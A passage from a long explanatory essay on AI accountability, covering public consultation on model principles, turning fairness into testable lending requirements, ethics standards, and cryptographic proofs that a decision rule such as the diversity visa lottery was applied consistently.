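Some critics think this is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus, so a machine that searches for agreeable wording may work against his idea. The rounds of criticism partly address this concern, because participants can criticise a bland draft. A company could also publish the remaining objections beside the group's statement.

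Participants in such a system still have to read and write, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the main constraint. One response is to have AI agents discuss on their behalf. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget: joining a discussion, sending an agent that had interviewed them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second, closing 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. But direct participation here meant talking to four AI agents that played other people, so the experiment didn't test how sending an agent compares with meeting real people.

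In separate simulations, agents had more influence when told to write longer messages or cooperate less. A company that uses agents should therefore keep these settings the same for everyone. The company may also lose the participants it most needs to hear from, because *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people who distrusted AI were especially unwilling to join a deliberation run by AI.

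### Turning the answers into principles

After removing duplicates and unusable suggestions, Huang and colleagues had 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95 per cent of A but only 40 per cent of B agree with a statement. About 77 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.38. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own set of principles, which it calls a constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. They chose it to make the two documents comparable, not as a judgement about how much agreement is enough.

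*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score partly answers the objection, since a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects only groups that the software detects. Thirty wheelchair users spread across both groups could all reject a statement and hardly change its score. The score also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. A statement that 90 per cent of each group agrees with scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

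Bell and colleagues try to preserve minority opinions by a different method. Their software clusters similar statements that people write about their values, and a cluster can contain as few as three statements. However, a later step still favours principles close to the centre of opinion.

A list of popular principles can also hide conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model. Borrowers might vote for both strict privacy and careful income checks. The lender would still have to ask them which matters more when it can't provide both.

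OpenAI's follow-up work shows how a summary can make people seem to agree when they don't. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 requests, many in participants' own words, along with a short version that keeps at most four compatible criteria per request. One request concerned the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion was to include relevant Islamic context, while another was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version omits both, so its readers wouldn't learn of the disagreement.

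Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects dominant views. Publishing the full set beside it is a good remedy. They tested how well the criteria captured preferences by asking 982 people to rank new responses. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

A company should take its draft principles back to the participants before adopting them. OpenAI didn't do this with its final proposals and listed the omission among the limits of its work. At this stage, members of the public can state their preferences and also point out where the text is too vague to apply, as people who examined AI legislation did in *AI-Voyager* (2026).

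### How much public input has changed

Anthropic's trial gives the clearest measurement, because the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

The models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for the other) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). Human raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers tested. It explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer.

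So public input noticeably changed some of the model's behaviour without making it less capable. It is less certain whether the model followed the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) still described the question as uninvestigated. Anthropic kept its own constitution and, according to its model card for Claude 3 (2024), added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights.

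OpenAI compared its participants' rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. An AI model ranked the same responses by its reading of the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The changes that followed were small. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic. It refused to allow more political content tailored to individuals and postponed a decision on allowing erotica for adults, although both proposals had substantial support among the participants.

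One objection to these results is that companies are consulting people without giving them any power. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes, but a group drawn from its own departments gives final approval. Public bodies can also override the people they consult, as Amsterdam did when it piloted a welfare-fraud model despite objections from a council of welfare clients.

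Companies have a partial reply. OpenAI worried that tailored political messages could allow mass manipulation, a risk that people ranking single responses had little chance to consider. A participant who wanted such messages could still accept that reason for refusing them, but would have less reason to accept a refusal that only protected the company's revenue.

A company can make its consultation more credible by announcing beforehand which questions participants will decide and which they will only advise on, and by promising a written reason for each proposal it rejects. Ethics as a Service goes further by having an independent board, rather than the company, develop the ethical code with the people affected.

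Participants' approval of the result is weak evidence that it is good. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a design project in which most participants modestly preferred the model trained on the project's judgements, but two who had joined after the workshops showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to prove much, but people may well like a result because they helped to make it. A lender should therefore also ask applicants who took no part what they think of the result.

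### Setting a date for review

The yearly review in the first commitment stops a company from repeatedly putting off an awkward discussion. But a year is too long to wait if a lender starts using its model for mortgages instead of small purchases, so the commitment should also name events that trigger an early review, such as a new use, a new source of data or a sharp rise in complaints. Participants should be able to call an early review too.

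The lender can bring back the same people for each review or recruit new ones. Returning participants remember why they settled on a principle and can tell whether the lender kept its promises. New participants are more likely to question what the first group took for granted, and they can include people the system has refused since the last review. It seems best to invite both and to begin each review with the record of unresolved objections.

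## Turning a principle into a requirement for one system

A consultation may leave a lender with a principle such as "lending should be fair", which an engineer cannot build or test. The second commitment in Morley and colleagues' proposal is to turn such a principle into a technical standard.

Medicine has already turned the principle of respect for patients into specific requirements. Basl, Sandler and Tiell (2021), in *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics*, explain that respect came to require informed consent, which has three conditions: the doctor discloses the relevant facts, the patient understands them, and nobody pressures her. Ethics committees and review boards then worked out what each condition means in practice, such as how much a patient must understand. The answers differ between an emergency room and an ordinary clinic, and the committees are still refining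 them decades later.

### The four levels of the Digital Catapult framework

Digital Catapult, which ran the pilot of Ethics as a Service, launched a framework in 2018 to help AI start-ups with this kind of translation. Morley and colleagues describe four levels. For fairness, they work like this:

1. The principle is justice, one of the five headings that summarise most AI guidelines.
2. The contextual meaning is "Promote diversity, equality and inclusion", one of seven concepts that interpret the five principles.
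3. The questions include whether the company has examined and documented possible biases in its data and processes, and whether it has a plan to reduce them.
4. The technical tools include Python libraries that look for bias in data.

A company goes through the framework at validation, verification and evaluation.

The second level is less contextual than it sounds, because every start-up gets the same seven concepts. Basl and colleagues fit requirements more closely to the organisation. They argue that a financial company must commit at least to non-discrimination, equal treatment and equal access, which might mean encouraging applications from varied communities, explaining refusals and undergoing regular audits. A public agency that pays benefits has a social mission, so justice may also require it to help the worst off and to presume that applicants are eligible.

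There is a bigger gap between the third and fourth levels. The questions in Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* (2021) "do not assume a universal 'correct' answer". This helps to start a discussion, but a lender using a software library must then decide which kind of difference between groups counts as bias and how much is too much. Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) notes that there are more than 21 mathematical approaches to fairness, each with different outcomes. The framework does not require the company to choose one and write down a limit. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that the framework is voluntary and relies on developers already being aware of the risks.

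The lender needs a statement that a test can show to be false, such as "Among applicants who would repay, the approval rates of men and women differ by no more than 3 percentage points." Even this is hard to test, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate this, perhaps from their payments to other lenders or by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It also needs enough data. With 1,000 applicants of each sex who would repay, and a true approval rate of 80 per cent for both, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 3 points in about one test in eleven. The requirement should also specify what happens after a failure, for instance that the lender stops using the model until it has found the cause.

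### A hundred applicants in each group

The choice of measure can change who gets a loan. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 60 in group A would repay but only 30 in group B. Suppose also that the lender can predict perfectly who will repay. If it approves exactly those people, it refuses no reliable applicant, but it approves group B at half the rate of group A. If it approves 45 people in each group, the rates are equal, but it refuses 15 reliable applicants in A and lends to 15 people in B who will default.

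| | Approve 60 in A, 30 in B | Approve 45 in each |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (A, B) | 60%, 30% | 45%, 45% |
| Reliable applicants refused | 0 | 15, all in A |
| Defaulters approved | 0 | 15, all in B |
| Reliable applicants approved (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 75%, 100% |
| Loans repaid (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 67% |

Choosing a number other than 45 doesn't help. If the lender approves n people in each group, and n is between 30 and 60, it refuses 60 − n reliable applicants in A and approves n − 30 defaulters in B:

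errors = (60 − n) + (n − 30) = 30

For any n from 30 to 60, the errors total 30, which is the difference between the numbers of reliable applicants in the two groups. Outside that range, the total is higher. Within it, the choice of n only determines who bears the errors. At n = 60 they are all bad loans in B, and at n = 30 they are all mistaken refusals in A.

The errors also cost money. If the lender earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €500 on each default, the first policy earns €9,000 and the second earns nothing. The 15 defaulters end up with debts and damaged credit records.

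Real predictors make mistakes, which adds another choice. Suppose a model approves 80 per cent of reliable applicants and 20 per cent of the others in both groups. It will approve 56 people in A and 38 in B. About 86 per cent of the approved people in A would repay, but only 63 per cent of those in B. Two people who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether the model is fair. One can call it fair because it makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, and the other can call it unfair because approved people in B are much less likely to repay.

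Basl and colleagues discuss a real dispute of this sort over COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white people, but it overpredicted reoffending for Black people and underpredicted it for white people. Basl and colleagues argue that the kind of mistake mattered more than overall accuracy in that setting.

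The figures of 60 and 30 depend partly on the lender's choices about what counts as a default and about the size and price of the loan. If lenders have usually charged group B more, some of its members may default because of the higher price. Suppose a cheaper or smaller loan raised the number of reliable applicants in B from 30 to 40. Equal approval would then require only 20 errors, and the approval gap without that requirement would also shrink. A lender that only compares ways of setting the cut-off would miss the option of changing the loan.

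### What the decision record must contain

Morley and colleagues want a company's staff to document in public how they followed the process, and why they made particular decisions, when, and who made them. That is a good start, but a lender could comply by writing that its product manager chose equal approval rates on 3 March because the company values fairness. Basl and colleagues ask for more. An organisation should identify every relevant principle of justice, involve the communities it affects most, and justify any compromise by the importance of some other consideration of justice. For the loan, a useful record would contain:

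1. the principle in the words that participants agreed, and the lender's reading of it;
2. the measure and the limit, with a date before the first test results, so that nobody could have picked a measure because the model passes it;
3. the options that the lender rejected, with the results for each group;
4. the people who bear the cost of the chosen option, and the reason for asking them to bear it;
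5. the laws that restrict the choice;
6. the source of the figures and their weaknesses, including the method for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid;
7. the names of those who decided, and any objections;
8. the result that would make the lender reopen the decision.

A lender that approves 60 applicants from group A and 30 from group B could write that it approves everyone who would repay, and that a loan harms a person who can't repay it. It would also have to answer the objection that group B's low repayment rate may result from past exclusion. It could do so by showing that it checked whether its own prices contributed to the defaults, and that it tried smaller loans.

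A lender that approves 45 in each group has a harder case to make. It might argue that families need credit to build wealth, that earlier discrimination explains much of the difference in repayment, and that lending strictly by repayment would prolong the damage. But it must also justify the policy to the 15 reliable applicants in A who would have got loans if they had been in B. If the groups were Finnish and Swedish speakers, these applicants could complain, much as the man in the Svea Ekonomi case did, that their language had cost them a loan, and the law might forbid the policy whatever the lender's reasons. If A and B were districts, a public bank with a legal mandate to lend in deprived districts would have a stronger case. Either way, the lender should record why it thinks the 15 people in B who will default are better off with a loan.

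Keeping such a record need not cost much. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) describes an ethics process for small companies that develop medical AI. Its designers kept the version history, meeting minutes and reasons for changes in a locked online folder. A lender could do the same, but it would have to publish the contents to meet Morley and colleagues' demand.

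### What the process standards add

IEEE 7000 is a more formal procedure from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. The working group approved the standard in June 2021 after replying to more than a thousand comments, according to Technology and Society. The standard has four main processes: exploring the context in which a system will operate, eliciting and ranking values, turning the values into requirements, and designing the system around the risks. A fifth deals with transparency.

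Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain how this works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group. First, the project team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions drawn from moral philosophy: what good or harm the system would do if many people used it, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which of the team's own moral rules it might threaten. In three case studies, each stakeholder's answers named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote.

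The team then groups the answers around core values. People rarely describe a value completely. Someone worried about privacy might object to a company selling recordings of his voice but not think of his other legal protections, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by seven criteria, such as whether the organisation avoids using people merely as a means. Finally, the team writes what the standard calls ethical value requirements, which can include testable thresholds. Some of these requirements have little to do with software. For example, a shop whose app lets elderly customers call for help must employ enough staff to answer them.

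All this goes into a value register. According to the version of the article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), the register also records whether the system delivered the expected values in its validation period, and a disappointing result can trigger a new analysis. IEEE 7000 therefore provides a place to record a testable limit, which the Digital Catapult framework does not.

The standard still lets the project team set the limit, and its ranking would not settle the loan example. It ranks whole values, such as fairness and privacy, and does not treat them as trade-offs. The lender's problem is a conflict between two readings of fairness, which would remain even if everyone ranked fairness first.

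Two newer standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC leave the same choice open. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, act on the findings, audit itself and keep improving, and an outside body can certify that it does so. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing those effects, including when to do it, whom to consider and what to document. A lender could follow both standards and approve either 60 and 30 or 45 and 45.

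There is little research on the use of these standards. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) used the same three moral theories as IEEE 7000 to study a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system. The theories helped participants find more values, and more varied and original ones, and identify possible harms. But a longer list of values doesn't mean that the finished product treats anybody better. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is as an open challenge for its method.

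### The same steps or the same answer

Morley and colleagues call their procedure "repeatable", which could mean that a company takes the same steps each time or that different teams taking those steps would reach the same answer. They clearly intend the first, since their precedent, privacy engineering, has a systematic process but no single result that every system must reach.

The second sense matters more to an applicant. Suppose two teams at one lender follow the same steps for the same loan, and one chooses 60 and 30 while the other chooses 45 and 45. An applicant's chances then depend on which team got the job, and context can't explain the difference because it is the same for both. Both teams would still satisfy procedural regularity, since each would announce its own rule and apply it consistently.

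Spiekermann and Winkler describe how students in Vienna examined a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of common ethical principles that included privacy, and it identified privacy as the main ethical issue. A second group skipped the list and talked to elderly customers in the shop. It decided that helpfulness was the most important value, because customers cared less about privacy if sharing their location got them quick service. The groups differed in both what they had read and whom they had met, so we can't tell which difference caused the disagreement. Still, they reached different answers about the same system, and a design team might easily start either way.

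Practitioners also differ in how they reason. In interviews for *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), many people who work with AI agents answered ethical questions by referring to the law, company policy or business practice, and these starting points led to different kinds of answers. A proper test would give several teams the same system, consultation results and procedure, and compare the requirements they write. None of these studies did that. The SAFE-AI designers planned to record the hours each phase took and the number of fairness measures each project defined, but this would not show whether two teams would define the same measures.

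One way to get the same answer from different teams is to leave less to judgement. Corrêa and colleagues built a demonstration of Ethics as a Service for Brazil that uses fixed questions with fixed answers, many of them based on Brazilian law. Each answer can raise or lower a score for principles such as privacy and transparency, and the score determines how demanding the recommendations are. Two teams that give the same answers get the same score, but that score also reflects the choices of whoever designed it. The UK Ministry of Justice says in *how to assess whether your service is ethical* (2025) that it adapted an ethics questionnaire from the music company Spotify and changed the scoring to avoid neutral results. The same service could presumably score differently before and after the change. Corrêa and colleagues leave the final decision to an outside human board, which reintroduces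 judgement.

Law can also lead different teams to more similar answers. A team ranking its values under IEEE 7000 has to consider existing law, and Spiekermann and Winkler say this would move privacy back up the list in the fashion shop, at least far enough for the system to comply. Privacy engineering therefore makes it look easier to turn a principle into a requirement than it is for a value like fairness. Data protection law sets out in some detail what privacy requires, whereas a lender choosing among 21 definitions of fairness has much less legal guidance.

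A lender can test its own procedure by giving two teams the same brief for an important product and comparing their requirements before the teams talk to each other. Where the requirements differ, the choice depended on who was on the team rather than on the procedure. The lender should then settle the point once, record the reasons and apply the answer to similar products.

### What practitioners say they need

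Several of the same authors next asked people who build AI systems what was stopping them. For *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) collected 54 survey responses from start-ups, larger companies and public bodies, and interviewed six people. Ninety-one per cent of respondents thought it very important to design AI products ethically, but many understood this narrowly. Privacy and security were the principles companies most often claimed to follow, at 41 per cent, while autonomy and solidarity came last at 7 per cent. The researchers suggest that companies accept the cost of data protection because the law requires it.

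Responsibility was also unclear. Only 13 per cent thought a company's executives should be responsible for ethical design. Fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew who to go to with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about ethics. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but said, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

The answers partly support the proposal. Thirteen per cent had used ethical design specifications and 28 per cent said they would find them useful, a wider gap than for codes of conduct, so people wanted help turning principles into requirements. But several interviewees said they would prefer enforceable standards, as long as these were relatable and practical. Start-ups that used the Digital Catapult framework often asked for a checklist, but Digital Catapult refused because it thought a checklist would encourage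 companies to do the minimum. Some people who would have to carry out an ethics procedure therefore want something stricter than its advocates want to give them.

The sample was small and was not chosen to be representative. Respondents found the survey through social media and mailing lists, and all the interviewees worked in the UK. The researchers also suspected that some people had not fully understood the questions and had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Their most practical suggestion was to put ethical questions into the software developers already use to plan their work, so that an ethics review becomes as routine as a code review.

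### What happened to the pilot

Digital Catapult does not appear to have published a formal evaluation of the Ethics as a Service pilot. Its 2020 report on consultations with more than 35 companies came out before Morley and colleagues announced the pilot. The companies generally liked the framework, though some wanted to know who should be responsible for each question and which questions to tackle first. The report doesn't include a count of products that changed as a result.

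Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021) describes a year of advice to Loomi, a start-up with about ten staff that made virtual personal assistants. The advisers gave Loomi a series of milestones, beginning with clear policies on user data. Loomi rewrote its explanations in plain English and added a button that tells users why they are seeing a recommendation. The share of website visitors who signed up reportedly rose by 45 per cent, though according to the report this is difficult to attribute to better communication alone. The report gives no comparable figure for fairness. Under the last milestone, the advisers suggested that Loomi consider exploring an evaluation of possible bias with academic researchers within a year.

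Digital Catapult later judged its own method less favourably, writing in *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*, an undated case study on the UK government's website, that without longer support the consultations "only create limited change". Advisers spent most of each session learning about the company, and discussed problems without showing the start-up how to solve them. Digital Catapult replaced the consultations with workshops, each built around one practical tool, and with sessions in which start-ups advise one another. One tool is a questionnaire that produces a label showing the state of a company's data ethics, which is fairly close to the stamp of approval Digital Catapult had earlier wanted to avoid. It has since closed the accelerator programme that hosted the original consultations.

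## Proving that the announced rule was applied

A lender that has chosen a rule and recorded its reasons still has to show that it applied the rule to every applicant. An applicant sees only her own result, so she can't tell whether someone changed the rule for her. If she suspects this, even an honest lender will find it hard to prove her wrong.

Procedural regularity, as Kroll and colleagues define it, comes down to four properties that engineers can build into a computer system:

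1. one policy for every decision;
2. a policy fixed before the decision-maker knows the decision-subjects;
3. decisions that others can reproduce;
4. random choices that no interested party controls.

### Why publishing the source code is not enough

Publishing the source code, which is the program as its programmers wrote it, does not on its own secure any of the four properties, though it is the obvious way to try to show them.

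A company can publish one program and run another. American voting machines often must run certified software, but according to Kroll and colleagues, officials have in many cases used newer, uncertified versions. A company's activity logs don't prove which program ran either, because someone with access can rewrite them.

Publication also doesn't show when the company wrote the code. A lender that publishes its program in June could have altered it in May to exclude someone who applied in April. To reproduce a decision, an outsider needs the applicant's data, which are usually private, and details such as the versions of other software on the machine.

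Random choices are the hardest to check. If a program picks winners at random, any set of winners is consistent with its code. A corrupt official could run it thousands of times in a few minutes and keep a result in which a friend wins.

Outsiders can still use published code to find mistakes, but they may miss some. The Heartbleed security flaw remained for two years in code that anyone could read.

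### Software verification

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking the results. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions has more than a trillion possible sets of answers, so a lender can test only a tiny fraction of them. Software verification instead uses logic to prove that a program has some property for every input.

The programmers first write a specification, which states exactly what the program must always do. A lender's specification might include the statement "the score does not depend on the applicant's mother tongue". They then build the program with tools that produce a proof of each statement, and another program can check the proof. Aircraft makers use these methods, and researchers have verified whole operating systems.

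Programmers have to plan from the start for proving that a program follows the announced rule. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program follows a given rule. Verification can also take a lot of resources, and it shows only that the program matches its specification. If the specification doesn't mention postcodes, the proof will still hold for a program that uses them as a proxy for language.

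### Cryptographic commitments

A verified program is little use to an applicant if the lender swaps it for another. A cryptographic commitment prevents an unnoticed swap. It works like a sealed envelope that the lender can hand to everyone:

1. The lender feeds its secret policy and a long random number, called the opening key, into a public mathematical function.
2. The function produces a short code, which the lender publishes in a newspaper or official gazette, so that the date is certain.
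3. If a court later asks for the policy, the lender hands over the policy and the opening key.
4. The court runs the function again and checks that it gets the same code.

Nobody can work out the policy from the code, and the lender can't feasibly find a different policy that produces the same code. Publishing one code in one place also stops the lender from showing different codes to different applicants.

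A lender could still seal a meaningless document, or refuse to open the envelope. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then punish the lender and assume the contents were unfavorable to it, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof makes it possible to detect a meaningless commitment without waiting for a court case, because it shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data.

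Kroll and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof to link three commitments. Commitment A contains the policy, B contains one applicant's data, and C contains the decision about her. The lender proves that applying the policy in A to the data in B gives the decision in C, and the applicant can check the proof without seeing the policy. If every applicant's proof uses the same A, and the lender published A before anyone applied, the lender has shown that it applied one policy to everyone and chose it in advance. The lender can also give each applicant the opening key to her own B, so that she can check her data.

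Many modern systems turn a calculation into polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1, so that anyone can check the calculation without seeing it. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. If a checker picks one point at random from a billion, a false calculation therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The lender adds random numbers so that the checker learns nothing about the policy or the data from the values the lender reveals. Real systems repeat or strengthen the check until the chance of successful cheating is negligible.

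The same technique can prove some facts about the policy itself, such as that an applicant would have received the same score if recorded as a different gender. Svea Ekonomi could not have produced such a proof for the Finnish applicant, because the scoring service gave men fewer points than women.

### A draw with five applicants

For random choices, Kroll and colleagues recommend starting from a small random number called a seed. The program calculates everything else from the seed by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw. The procedure must also prevent anyone from choosing a seed that gives the result they want.

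Suppose an official has to pick two winners from applicants 12, 25, 33, 58 and 76. The draw works like this:

1. The official closes the list of applicants and publishes a commitment to it.
2. She chooses a secret number *a* from 0 to 96 and publishes a commitment to that too. She chooses 41.
3. Someone rolls two ten-sided dice in public to get a second number *b*, rolling again if it is above 96. The dice give 70.
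4. The official reveals 41, and everyone checks it against her commitment.
5. The seed is (*a* + *b*) mod 97, which means the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Here it is 111 − 97 = 14.
6. Each applicant's score is the seed times the applicant's number, mod 97. The two lowest scores win.

For example, applicant 58 gets 58 × 14 = 812, which leaves a remainder of 36. The first column of scores below gives the honest result.

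| Applicant | Score with seed 14 | Score with seed 89 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 71 | **1** |
| 25 | **59** | 91 |
| 33 | 74 | 27 |
| 58 | **36** | **21** |
| 76 | 94 | 71 |

Applicants 58 and 25 win. The official could not steer the result because she fixed *a* before she knew *b*. The dice-roller could not steer it either, even with loaded dice, because *a* was still secret.

Now suppose that the official can choose *a* after seeing the dice, and wants applicant 12 to win. A seed of 89 would give applicant 12 a score of 1, the best possible, because 12 × 89 = 1,068, which is one more than 11 × 97. To get that seed she needs (*a* + 70) mod 97 = 89, so she announces that her number was 19. Applicants 12 and 58 win, and applicant 25 loses a place. The announcement doesn't look suspicious, because 19 is as plausible a random number as 41.

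Even with an honestly chosen seed, she could cheat by assigning application numbers after the draw. If the seed were 14, she would give her friend the number 7, because 7 × 14 = 98 and the score is again 1. She therefore has to commit to the list first. The rules also have to treat a lost opening key as misconduct. Otherwise, she could get a new draw whenever she disliked the result by claiming to have lost her key.

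Real systems use far larger numbers and replace the multiplication with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any data into a short code and that nobody knows how to run backwards. A hash would stop the official from calculating the seed she wants, but the commitment would still be necessary because she could guess. With two winners among five applicants, she would need only two or three guesses on average to find a value of *a* that suits her friend.

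The public number can come from dice, numbered balls or a trusted organisation, but each has weaknesses. Someone can weight the dice or chill certain balls to recognise them by touch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust it because the National Security Agency influenced one of its earlier standards. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest mixing several sources, including numbers from the applicants.

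### The diversity visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the diversity visa lottery, which offers up to 55,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The State Department sorts applicants into six regions by country of birth and ranks those in each region at random. It takes a set number from the top of each list, and the winners can then apply for a visa.

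The draw for 2012 went wrong. According to the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court that heard a case about it, the department received almost 15 million applications and posted the results on 1 May 2011, but over 90 per cent of the winners had applied on the first two days. The department took the results down four days later, after about 22,000 winners had seen them, then cancelled them and held the draw again.

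The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) reports that in November 2010 managers decided to stop using a commercial statistics program that had worked for years, and asked a contractor to write a new one. A coding error made the new program's ranking non-random, so it took 98 per cent of the winners from the first two days and picked several members of the same families. The contractor had tested only whether the regional limits and the total were correct. Nobody told the company that ran the old program about the change, and it was still preparing to use that program.

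The inspector general blamed poor management. But the department had also violated the second property, because it chose the new program only in November, when people had been applying since 5 October. An official could therefore have favoured early applicants.

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs alone would not have caught the error. The department could have committed to the faulty program, run it honestly and proved that the skewed results came from it. It needed to check the program against the law, either by verification or by a simple test with made-up applications to see whether the application date affected the chance of winning.

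In the redesign by Kroll and colleagues, the department would:

1. publish a commitment to its program long before the draw;
2. commit to the data of all the applicants;
3. obtain a seed at a public ceremony or with the help of independent organisations, and combine it with a number that the department had committed to earlier;
4. run the draw and publish a zero-knowledge proof that this program and these data gave the announced result;
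5. let an oversight body check that the program does what the law requires.

The proof matters for safety as well as fairness. Some people suspect that the United States uses the lottery to reward its collaborators, and this suspicion can expose winners to reprisals at home. A winner could use the proof as evidence that she won by chance. Publishing the list of applicants would also let outsiders check the draw, but it would reveal who wants to emigrate. Replacing names with record numbers would hide applicants' identities, but an official could then assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

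The department isn't holding the lottery now, which is a more basic problem. The State Department's *Changes to Entry Period for 2027 Diversity Visa (DV) Program* (2025) announced that registration for the 2027 lottery would be delayed while the department changed the entry process. Hindustan Times' *US halts diversity immigrant visa issuance worldwide* (2026) reported in September that the department had also stopped issuing diversity visas, including to people who had already won, while it reviewed its screening.

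On 14 October 2026 a federal judge ordered the department to open registration by 1 November. According to Rahman's *Green card update* (2026), an appeals court suspended that order on 29 October because the law firm that sued probably had no right to, and a Russian lawyer who wants to enter the lottery filed a new case on 1 November. Rahman still quotes the appeals court as saying that the department had failed to open registration without explanation, "effectively canceling" the programme. A bill to abolish the lottery is also before Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Court Sets DV-2027 Registration Dates as Lawmaker Seeks Lottery Repeal* (2026). Making a department hold a draw takes a court or a legislature, because cryptography can only show that the draw was run properly.

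### What proofs cost for machine-learning models

A lottery program or a table of credit points is small, so proving its results takes fairly little computation. A large language model does billions of calculations for each token, or fragment of a word, it produces. Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that their methods could be inefficient for some uses, and for years that inefficiency ruled out large models.

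Proving times have since fallen quickly. The system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in about 22 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a 2026 system from the AI company Anthropic, which handles a model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

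| System | Parameters in the model | Proving time | Keeps the model secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | about 0.1 billion | about 22 s | yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | no |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | yes |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and because a FlashProve proof, by default, checks only the one token that follows the text, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

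These proofs are now affordable for important decisions, but not for every output. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a decision as large as a mortgage. But generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so a company with millions of chatbot users would need far more computers to prove every answer. The Sable proof is also large, at about 135 mebibytes, and Solberg intends it for auditors of models whose parameters are already public.

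Checking only a random part of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few of them for checking. This gives weaker assurance about any one answer, but a company that cheats often will probably get caught.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) develops a more elaborate version of spot-checking. If half of the work is wrong, 20 random checks will miss it only about once in a million times. Song uses 315 checks because a dishonest company could keep making new proofs until one passed by luck. At this default setting, a company could still pass with just under half of the work wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes 2,073 checks and 6.6 times the resources for the proof. That may be good enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it is less reassuring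 to a loan applicant, since someone could alter a decision by changing one word.

### Rules that are learned, updated or random

Machine learning also makes it harder to say what the announced rule is. If a lender trains a model on past loans, the source code shows only how the model learns. The rule that decides an application is in the model's parameters, so the lender has to commit to them as well.

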